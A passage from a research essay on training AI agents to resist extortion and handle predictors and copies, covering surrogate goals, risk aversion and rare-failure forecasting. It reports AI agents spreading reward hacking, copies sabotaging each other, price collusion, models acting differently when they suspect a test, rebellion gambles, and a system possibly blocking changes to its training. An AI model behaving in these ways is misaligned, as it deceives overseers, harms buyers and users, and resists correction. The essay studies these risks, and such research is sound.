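Above this threshold, even a CDT agent refuses, because refusing causes the later threats to stop. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also learn to refuse if each training episode includes those later threats. If each threat is a separate episode, the algorithm in effect sets δ to zero and the system learns to concede.

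The threshold also depends on the size of the demand. If the threatener asks for 9 instead of 3, refusing is better whenever δ is above 0.1. If she asks for 1, δ has to be above 0.9. A system that learns from repeated dealings may therefore refuse large demands but still pay small ones, and someone who wants to exploit it can ask for a little at a time.

The threatener may also persist after a refusal. If each refusal has only a 50% chance of driving the threatener away, refusing is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.82. If the chance is 10%, δ must be above 0.96. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that repetition supports cooperation only when the players care enough about later rounds and gain enough from cooperating. They describe a model in which players hear about one another's defections through a social network. As conditions in the model gradually worsened, the group that could sustain cooperation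 suddenly shrank from everyone to no one.

Most agents deal with many strangers, so refusing a threat protects them only if the next threatener hears about it. Anthropic notes that agents currently enter markets with "no reputation to lose". Engineers have begun to build reputation systems for agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists one protocol, ERC-8004, for checking an agent's identity and past behavior. This could help an agent become known for refusing, but it could also help extortionists find agents that give in.

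Agents also need to last long enough to benefit from a reputation. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, has a "Fierce Selection" setting that removes three agents every three rounds to test whether the market still produces good work when agents cannot expect to stay long. In the extortion game, fast replacement lowers δ for the individual agent, but δ stays close to 1 for the developer because the replacement is usually another copy of the same model, and the threatener can threaten that copy too.

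### Refusing only when someone is watching

Refusing a threat helps the system's reputation only if other people find out. Suppose that nine in ten threats are public, so other potential threateners see the response, and the tenth is a private threat from someone who will never return. Taking each threat separately, the system loses least by refusing the public ones and conceding to the private one. It then refuses 90 per cent of all threats, above the 75 per cent that deters threats in the one-off game. But a threatener who chooses a private channel gains 3 every time, because the system always concedes there.

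More experience of the same kind would not remove this weakness, because conceding leaves the system better off than refusing in each private case. A test before release might also miss it, because a system that suspects a test has good reason to behave as it would in public. Someone with a copy of the weights could find the weakness by running the copy in private.

Newcomb's problem has a similar gap. Suppose the visible box holds 1, the prize in the opaque box is 10, and the predictor expects a player to do whatever she did last time. One-boxing costs her 1 this round and earns her an extra 10 in the next. It therefore pays if another round is more than 10 per cent likely, which an ordinary learner can find out from experience.

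But suppose an agent believes it is facing its last Newcomb-like problem. It has nothing more to gain from being predictable, so it takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets 1 instead of the 10 that a reliable one-boxer would have got. If everyone knows in advance which problem is the last, the same reasoning removes the incentive to one-box on the problem before it, and so on back to the first, as in the chain-store paradox.

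Agents seldom know which dealing will be their last. A learner that starts out ignorant also has to care about the future to benefit from what it learns. It might practise on many small problems, each scored separately, and discover that it does better by deciding early, while the predictor can still see the decision. It would then have a reason to one-box that doesn't depend on later rounds.

Repeated dealings are a good source of feedback in everyday commerce, where there is always another customer. They are a less convincing one when the stakes are highest. A threat large enough to ruin the target is likely to be the last it faces, and a capable system will know that. Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as their example of a game without repetition.

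### From a loss to a change in the weights

Losing money in deployment does not change a system's weights. Someone has to log what happened, notice that it was a loss, attribute it to the model's disposition, and retrain the model accordingly. If each of these four steps worked half the time, independently of the others, 100 cases a day would produce about six corrections a day, or more than 2,000 a year. The argument from scale could easily hold at that rate. But the steps are not independent, and some kinds of cases are likely to fail at one of them every time.

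Developers can't log negotiations when a customer runs a downloaded model on its own computers or keeps the negotiations confidential. Even a complete transcript usually ends when the task does, so it leaves out any later demands that a concession attracts.

People can fail to notice when their agent gets them a worse deal. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent, either Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Items sold for $3.64 more on average when the seller's agent was Opus rather than Haiku, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost equally, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the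 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Those were friendly trades among colleagues. Under extortion, an agent that concedes finishes its task at a slightly higher cost, which its owner may never question. An agent that refuses may leave its owner with a loss more than three times as large that is easy to blame on the agent. The developer would therefore learn far more from complaints about the losses from refusing than about the losses from conceding, and nobody would complain about the threats an agent had deterred.

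A developer cannot attribute a loss to the model without knowing what another model would have done. The Project Deal researchers could work this out because the same people offered the same goods in four parallel markets. A firm that sells a bicycle once does not learn what a better agent would have charged. A disappointed seller could also easily blame the wrong thing, such as instructions that were too soft. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers allowed for those participants' higher asking prices.

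A developer that gets this far may still not change the weights, because adding a line to the agent's instructions, such as a ban on paying anyone who makes threats, is often quicker. This protects customers who use the standard instructions, but the disposition to pay returns whenever someone runs the model without them. Retraining on the outcomes in the developer's logs may make the problem worse, because the logs contain only threats that were received. Chen and Huang describe this problem in repeated retraining.

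### Why a million copies are not a million trials

People respond to blackmail in many different ways, so others can compare the results. A million copies of one model, however, have the same weights and therefore the same refusal rate. Developers can learn from the copies' experiences very accurately how often this policy concedes and how much is lost with each concession, but not how many threats a firmer policy would have attracted, because none of the copies follows one. For that purpose, each released version of the model counts as a single trial. A developer that releases four versions a year gets four trials, and much else will have changed between them.

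Correlation also reduces what a large number of cases can reveal about chance events. If any two of *n* outcomes have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a million copies and a correlation of just 0.01, this comes to about 100.

Copies also tend to fail on the same day. Suppose 1,000 agents each make a serious mistake on one day in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents fail every day, and the developer soon has many cases to learn from. If the agents always fail together, the developer sees an average of 99 days without a mistake for each day on which all 1,000 fail. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the developer gets no warning from smaller failures.

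Anthropic found many signs of this uniformity. When 30 agents started a programming project at the same time, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which badly hurt their scores. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

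The company expects more variety in real deployments, where agents have different histories and come from different developers. That variety would give some protection against accidents, but less against an adversary. An extortionist who finds wording that works on one copy can send it to all the others before the first victim reports anything.

### What agents pick up from one another

Agents that share their work can change one another's behaviour without retraining. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

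Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

If resistance to extortion spread as easily as cheating, a few agents that refused successfully could teach all the others within hours. But which behaviour appeared to succeed strongly influenced Vaid's agents. In small teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the shared record labelled as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Seeing honest teammates fail also encouraged cheating. After seeing six of them fail the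 faulty test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, while none did in teams of similar size that began with an empty record.

Vaid's tasks did not include threats. If the same pattern holds for threats, an agent that pays an extortionist and finishes its task would tempt others to pay, while an agent that refuses and suffers the consequences would discourage others from refusing.

Warnings could help spread better behaviour, provided they come early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater and no warning. The number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest teammate in the team chat, and to 2 with two warnings. But if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. An agent that reports an extortion attempt before any colleague has paid may therefore achieve much more than one that reports it afterwards.

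The effects were also short-lived, because the models' weights stayed the same. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure dropped to 39 per cent. These lessons, good or bad, mostly disappear when the conversation ends unless someone uses the shared records to train a later model. Vaid considers it an open question whether that would make the cheating permanent.

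Agents' existing dispositions mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. Its training had evidently determined this behavior before it worked with any teammates.

### Will commercial incentives be enough?

Companies can hardly overlook copies of a model that sabotage each other, though they may miss an occasional concession to an extortionist. Anthropic had three instances of the same model rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The instances soon treated the interference as deliberate, disabling one another's accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still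 unsettled after four hours.

Companies also have a lot to gain from copies that work well together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites an Anthropic research tool in which several copies of Claude divide up a question. The tool did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test. Anthropic had set each copy's role through detailed instructions, and Epoch AI predicted that developers would replace such instructions with training that teaches models when to create helpers and how to avoid getting in their way.

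A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* asked why anyone should expect companies to neglect the problem. The reply was that the commercial incentives are all consistent with son-of-CDT. A developer profits when copies of its model cooperate on a customer's task, but earns nothing when they reason well about distant agents that no one can ever reach.

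The commenter answered that training against defection would probably move a model towards EDT, FDT or UDT instead, and that acausal cooperation could follow as a side effect. Another participant thought a model might just as easily learn to evaluate each decision from its developer's perspective, or to choose whatever its developer would score highly. Its copies would then cooperate whenever cooperation benefits the developer, and its behaviour in other cases would depend on the developer's own decision theory.

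The dispute depends on how models generalise, and no experiment has yet tested it directly. Kimi's training on games changed its opinions on abstract questions, which makes the side effect the commenter describes plausible. But a company that pays only for good teamwork has no reason to check that the side effect occurs, or to stop later training on something else from removing it.

Commercial incentives can also favour behaviour that harms others. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Every seller gained from this cooperation at the buyers' expense. With threats, the problem is too little cooperation, because each company gains by leaving others to bear the losses from refusing.

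### Competition between model families

Training within one model tends to favour defection against copies, but customers also choose between models. Another commenter on the Kimi experiment compares this to competition between biological populations. If developers start with several model families, such as Kimi, Qwen and Gemma, the families whose copies cooperate best would score higher as groups. More people would then use those families and cooperation would spread, even though defectors outscore cooperators inside each family. The commenter asks which effect is stronger, but nobody in the discussion answers.

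A simple model from evolutionary biology suggests when cooperation would spread in the copy game, where a player can pay 1 to give the other player 2. In the model, each attempt at the game leaves offspring in proportion to its score, and copies play only within their own family. Cooperation spreads if the variance in cooperation rates between families is greater than the average variance in behaviour within them. If two equally common families cooperate 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the variance between them is 0.16 and the variance within each is 0.09, so cooperation becomes more common. If they cooperate 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the variances are 0.01 and 0.24, and defection becomes more common.

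Training also selects much faster than customers do. Kimi became a defector in 70 training steps, whereas customers need weeks or months to compare products and change supplier. Competition between families can favour cooperation only if training leaves some cooperative families to choose from.

Model families differ in ways that customers might care about. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents trade for customers and businesses, found that some models were easier to manipulate than others, and that differences in performance grew as the market became more complex. But customers choose a model for everything it does. Suppose a model completes each task for one cent less than its rival but pays extortionists, and one task in ten million involves a threat. A customer who knows this should still choose the cheaper model unless each concession costs more than $100,000,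 so the market favors the model that pays extortionists when concessions cost less than that.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the related claim that the effort and competition behind advanced AI will remove any tendency to accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Bales agrees that these pressures make systems less exploitable, but doubts that they remove every weakness. A weakness does no harm until someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to, and fixing it takes effort that could have gone into something more profitable. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences that are exploitable in this way, yet these boards survive in a ruthless commercial world.

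Bales discusses trades rather than threats, but the reasoning applies to both. Competition should produce systems that resist the kinds of extortion that people often attempt. It has little effect on weaknesses that no one has yet exploited, including any that an adversary is saving for a valuable target.

### Which situations can deployment correct?

Deployment provides the most useful feedback when the same situation recurs, the better act leads to a visibly better result, and the developer bears the loss. The table applies these conditions to the main cases.

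| Situation | Can deployment correct it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that obstruct each other on shared work | Yes, and it has probably begun to | The losses are frequent and obvious, and one company controls all the copies |
| Demands from threateners who come back | Often | Refusing costs less over time, if the developer counts the later threats |
| Predictors who rely on past behaviour | Often | One-boxing today fills the box tomorrow |
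| Private threats that will not be repeated | Rarely | Conceding is cheaper in every case that anyone records |
| Predictors who can read the weights | Only by comparing whole versions of the model | All copies of a version share the same policy |
| A first threat with ruinous stakes | Only if good habits carry over from smaller threats | There may be no later case to learn for |
| Acausal dealing | No | No result ever arrives |

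Whether feedback from repeated dealings comes in time to help against ruinous threats depends largely on how many smaller threats come first. If systems receive 100 threats a day and a developer takes three months to turn a loss into a better model, about 9,000 threats arrive before the first correction. If one threat in a million is ruinous, the first will take about 27 years to arrive on average, which leaves time for many corrections. If one in a thousand is ruinous, the first will arrive after about ten days on average, well before the first correction. These figures assume that ruinous threats arrive at random, but an extortionist with a private copy of the model can practise on it and save her first real threat for the most valuable target.

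## Can developers create the missing experience on purpose?

If threats, predictors and hostile copies are too rare in ordinary training, developers can write thousands of such cases and train the model on them before a serious one arrives. They can do this before an extortionist has a chance to practise on a copy of the model.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many cases this would take. The researchers trained small language models on games whose best decisions could be calculated exactly. Reinforcement learning had an even chance of establishing a behaviour when a training run was expected to include about 35 groups of attempts in which the behaviour succeeded. It did not matter whether those groups came from new or repeated problems. When the behaviour was rare in the models' initial training text, reinforcement learning failed to establish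 it and made the models show it even less often.

If a system refuses one threat in 1,000, about 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a refusal. A training run would then need about 2,200 groups to get 35 that contain a refusal, on average. If one question in ten million contains a threat, ordinary training would need 22 billion questions to produce those 2,200 groups. A developer could instead produce them from 100 written threats, each used 22 times.

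Scoring the cases is harder than creating them. A grader that counts only how much the system loses in each threat will reward conceding, so training on more threats would just teach the wrong response faster. Developers have to decide which response is right and reward it directly.

Developers need to take the same care with games against copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* proposes a contest in which one team designs training that pushes a model towards CDT and another team looks for defences. The defenders might teach the model to choose the policy it would want all its copies to follow. The model would then always cooperate in the original game, leaving no defections for the algorithm to reinforce.

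The attackers could respond by raising a lone defector's payoff from 2 to 4. If every copy cooperates with probability *p*, the average score becomes 3*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when *p* is 0.75, so the best policy now includes some defection. The attempts that defect also outscore the rest, so unless the model can randomise reliably, training gradually teaches it to defect every time. The defenders could give it a tool that generates random numbers. Or they could tell it to reason by CDT during training, hoping that it will link the habit to the instruction and drop it when the instruction is gone, though this could also strengthen the habit.

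### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

Developers may not know how often a system should refuse an extortionist's demands. This matters less if the system has a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that its owner gives it so that threateners can target something the owner doesn't care about, which makes the threat harmless to carry out.

Bob wants to protect himself from Alice's threat to spend $100 on advertisements against his business, so he makes his agent object to Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it objects to the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent concede. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

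According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

In the extortion game, if Bob's agent refuses half of all threats, a surrogate goal cuts his average loss per threat from 6.5 to 1.5. He loses 3 when the agent concedes, with or without the surrogate goal, but when it refuses he loses nothing instead of 10. The threatener's expected gain is still 3 − 4*r*, so she is no worse off. Bob benefits without needing to know whether half is the right refusal rate, although a better rate would reduce his losses further.

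This works only if the agent treats both kinds of threat alike. If it reasons that burning money hurts nobody and refuses more often, Alice will go back to threatening the advertisements. Ordinary training would encourage such refusals, because a grader that counts Bob's actual losses scores −3 for conceding to the surrogate threat and 0 for refusing. The grader has to count the burned money as if Bob had lost 10. Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

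Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to concede when she threatens the advertisements. But this would also change how the agent responds to people who have never heard of surrogate goals, perhaps for the worse.

#### The 2026 experiment

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing money from burning. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as the rumours would have cost him. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

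The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that pointless threats are very rare in training text. If a character in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves otherwise, the victim probably has some reason to care about the loaves. The researchers adjusted the instructions until the models gave in to some ordinary threats and fewer pointless ones.

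They then compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning GPT-3.5, which means training it further on examples. The third was scaffolding, meaning program code that calls the model several times. In the first call, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat in another call and responds to the translation in a last one. The fourth added fine-tuning for the translation step.

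To measure success, the researchers compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and to the surrogate threat after it. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the squares, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, to check that the models did not start protecting banknotes in general.

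| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change in behaviour where nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Scaffolding works well because the model call that answers the threat receives only an ordinary threat. The model can't reason that burning money does no harm, or start writing like a game theory textbook. If detection and translation were perfect, it would respond to surrogate threats exactly as it does to ordinary ones. A plain prompt includes both the surrogate threat and the explanation when the model decides, so either could affect its answer.

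The researchers recorded how a model responded to ordinary threats, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training on GPT-3.5's own responses worked better than training on those of the stronger GPT-4.

The researchers favour scaffolding because it has the fewest side effects. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so the surrogate goal disappears when someone runs the model without the extra code. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate many of the threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced a result.

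The scenarios allowed only two responses, conceding or refusing. A real agent might call the police or run advertisements of its own, and the equivalent response to burning money is unclear. The experiment also did not include a threatener who could choose her target, so it did not test whether surrogate goals divert threats.

#### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining that leaves every party better off. DiGiovanni describes another, in which two agents who fail to agree simulate a war and accept its outcome instead of fighting. Each side keeps its bargaining power but avoids the damage of a real war.

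Such arrangements can tempt agents to demand more, just as insurance can tempt drivers to take risks. If Alice expects no real war, she may hold out for a larger share. Bob therefore has reason to take part only if her demands would be the same whether or not he did.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make or recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for such commitments. It also plans to test whether a model suggests a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable, understands the definition, and gathers available information before making a high-stakes decision. The tests would start with conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents and to simulated diplomacy.

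DiGiovanni admits that it is uncertain how much we can learn about later models from current ones, and that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. Even a researcher who writes the prompts may therefore have to search for the ones that produce clear failures.

### Does training at low stakes carry over to high stakes?

Developers can't train a system on real catastrophes, so a good disposition learned in smaller cases has to carry over to them. The closest test so far concerns attitudes to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. A system with bad goals would then prefer a modest but reliable payment over a gamble on seizing power.

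One of its examples gives wealth of *w* dollars a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. A system with this utility would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, and a 51 per cent chance of about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. A system that valued every dollar equally would give up that 50 per cent chance only for more than half the universe.

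Developers can train models on gambles over small sums, but safety depends on how the models treat gambles over enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned on small sums carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on prizes of up to $100, then offered it a choice between cooperating for a likely, modest reward and rebelling for a less likely, astronomically large one. The table shows how often it cooperated.

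| Method | Cooperated at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that training on small cases can affect behaviour in huge ones. But even the best versions rebelled nearly a third of the time, and the researchers do not consider the method reliable enough to be a failsafe.

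Resistance to extortion would have to carry over even better. In the extortion game, a system that refuses 70 per cent of threats falls short of the 75 per cent needed to deter them. Larger demands require more reliable refusal, so a disposition that weakens as the stakes rise would fail against the largest demands.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote short "constitutions" of first-person statements describing, for example, a model that is risk-averse with its own resources but still accepts plainly good bets. They then trained the model to respond more like a copy of itself that could read the constitution. The 960 training situations were open-ended, without the menus of numbered options used in the tests.

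They also tested the models on decisions in new formats, including some made through a software tool or in the middle of a larger task. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time in these formats. Versions trained by the earlier methods did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. When asked to divide a budget freely, these versions often answered in the layout they had learned and staked everything on the gamble. On two Gemma models, however, the earlier methods did as well or better.

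Describing what the model is like ("I am risk-averse") worked better than giving it procedures to follow on all four models. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. For extortion, this suggests that developers should try describing an agent that does not give in to threats, as well as listing threats and correct responses, but nobody has tested this yet.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) found similar transfer with another skill. The researchers fine-tuned models to keep their beliefs fixed while the advantages and disadvantages of each option changed. Across 20 datasets, the skill often carried over to subjects and wordings the models had not seen in training. Models also learned to recognise when they lacked information needed to justify a decision. An agent could use this skill when it cannot tell a threat from a sincere warning.

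### When a model recognises the exercise

Kimi K2.6 recognised the prisoner's dilemma although no prompt used the usual terms. Some prompts hardly looked like games. One asked for a haiku and made the payoffs depend on whether the poem mentioned a river. In a transcript from halfway through training, Kimi wrote that a prompt might be testing which of two kinds of reasoning it would use, and concluded that the mention of a copy was a cue to cooperate.

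Scenarios with very high stakes are especially hard to make believable. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their models to treat absurdly large sums as standing for real resources, because the models otherwise tended to object that the sums were far larger than the world economy.

A system may still learn from a threat it knows is invented, just as people learn the way out from a fire drill they know is a drill. But refusing a real threat may be ruinous, so a system could learn to refuse only when nothing is at stake. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of invented threats and refuses all of those, but refuses only half of the threats it believes are real. It would then refuse 99.5 per cent of threats in testing but only 50 per cent of real ones.

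Developers can make exercises harder to recognise by hiding threats inside long, ordinary tasks and varying their form. They can also use real money, so that a system that concedes actually loses something. For safety and cost, the sums would have to be small, and exercises with enormous stakes would still have to be simulated. Developers therefore still depend on training transferring to situations where enormous stakes are real, and this kind of transfer was only partial in the experiments on risk.

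### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

Developers also need to know whether the training worked. Ordinary testing could take millions of trials to rule out rare failures, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities from fewer trials.

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several such methods on small language models. The most successful, importance sampling, picks inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for having picked them. Suppose one threat in a million contains a phrase that makes a system pay half the time, and the system never pays otherwise. Random tests would almost certainly miss the phrase. A tester who finds it can write 100 threats that include it, see about 50 payments, and multiply one half by one in a million to get an overall rate of one in two million.

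In 2025 Erik Jones and co-authors described a way to forecast rare behaviour from a modest number of test prompts. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave. This can reveal risks too small to appear in a few trials, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. They then track how the highest probability grows as they add prompts, and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

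Here is an invented example for a system that has never been seen to pay.

| Number of different threats | Highest probability of paying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000, or 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100, or 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10, or 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of threats halves the exponent, from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. The method relies on the highest probabilities following a regular pattern like this. Although the model never paid in the tests, developers can use the results to predict that one threat among 100,000 will work about one time in ten. Jones and co-authors found that such forecasts could be accurate for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

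This helps with the shortage of cases, because the developer gets a warning before anyone loses money. But the forecast, like the rule of three, can be wrong about an extortionist who searches for a threat that works. The probabilities are also harder to calculate for a model that reasons at length, because it can reach the same decision through a vast number of different chains of reasoning.

### Which disposition should developers train?

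A wide range of risk aversion would work, so developers don't need to hit an exact level. If a system's aversion to risk is 10,000 times weaker than in Forethought's example, the payment needed to prevent a rebellion rises from $394 to about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable system. Too much aversion is also a problem, because the system might steal $10 when it is almost sure to succeed instead of working for a less certain $394.

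Decision theory has no such agreed range, and developers have reasons both for and against cooperation between copies. DTBench can show which theory a model favours, but it can't determine which one the model should favour.

A developer could try to avoid the dispute by training a model to behave in particular ways, such as refusing one-off threats from reliable predictors, without endorsing a decision theory. But training Kimi on one kind of game changed its opinions on abstract questions, and training a model to refuse threats might affect its views just as broadly.

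Training on other subjects can also shift a model's decision theory. After Dhoot and colleagues gave four models character training for risk aversion, all four agreed somewhat less with EDT on DTBench, and three agreed more with CDT. The researchers think this suits risk aversion. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about many copies may expect the copies' wins and losses to average out, and so be more willing to gamble. A developer who hopes for acausal cooperation would consider the same change harmful.

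All four models also became more inclined to favor quick rewards over later ones. That could be a bad trait in an agent that must accept a loss now to deter threats later. A developer who looked only at the risk scores would have missed both changes.

The transfer that makes deliberate training attractive also spreads its mistakes. If developers wrongly teach a model to refuse every demand, all its copies will refuse sincere warnings too, and their owners will suffer losses that conceding would have prevented. If developers wrongly teach it to cooperate with copies whatever the purpose, the copies may hide one another's misconduct when they are supposed to report it. Ordinary training leaves such dispositions partly to chance, so different developers may end up with different flaws, whereas a popular training set with the wrong answers could give many model families the same flaw.

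### Should developers leave the question open?

Developers could respond to the disagreement by postponing the choice. They could avoid training models towards any decision theory, forbid models to make irreversible commitments, and let people and better AI systems study the matter first. As a small example, the constitutions that Dhoot and colleagues wrote describe the model's degree of risk aversion as a setting that its developers can change.

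Developers can keep options open with little effort. DiGiovanni suggests that those who forbid a system to change its values without human approval could add an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. Developers could also include good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in the training data without requiring the model to use them. DiGiovanni thinks capable systems will probably adopt such arrangements anyway, but that the stakes are high enough to justify making this more likely.

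Postponing the choice of a target is risky because the model will have dispositions anyway. An adjustable refusal policy may also fail to deter threats, because a threatener can hope that the developers will change the setting once threatened. The threatener can also set a short deadline, such as the 24 hours in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail example, which may pass before the system receives advice.

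An agent may also have to adopt a surrogate goal early. If it does so before settling its demands, it sets them knowing that it will care about the threats they provoke. Otherwise, whoever sets the demands may have no stake in the surrogate goal and ask for too much, and other agents might then refuse to respect that goal. DiGiovanni treats this as an open question, but if the worry is right, a developer who waits for a complete theory could lose one of the safest options.

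A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that developers must choose between two dispositions that seem equally likely to be right, and that a permanent mistake costs 100. Choosing now costs 50 on average. If they wait, research will identify the right disposition four times in five, so the average loss falls to 20, provided that no decisive case arrives first. Let *q* be the probability that one does. If an undecided system handles that case no better than a coin toss, the average loss from waiting is

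50*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 30*q*,

which is below 50 whenever *q* is below 1. But if extortionists pick out undecided systems and always win, the loss is 20 + 80*q*, and waiting is better only if *q* is below 37.5 per cent.

The comparison also changes if developers can undo what they train. They could then teach the disposition that looks best today and replace it when they learn more, which would protect the system in the meantime. This approach suits threats better than acausal dealing. A system may face extortion soon, and developers can test a provisional policy of refusal against simulated extortionists. They can't get results from distant agents to test a policy for acausal dealing, and if a CDT-leaning system gains control over its own training, it may never let anyone replace its decision theory.
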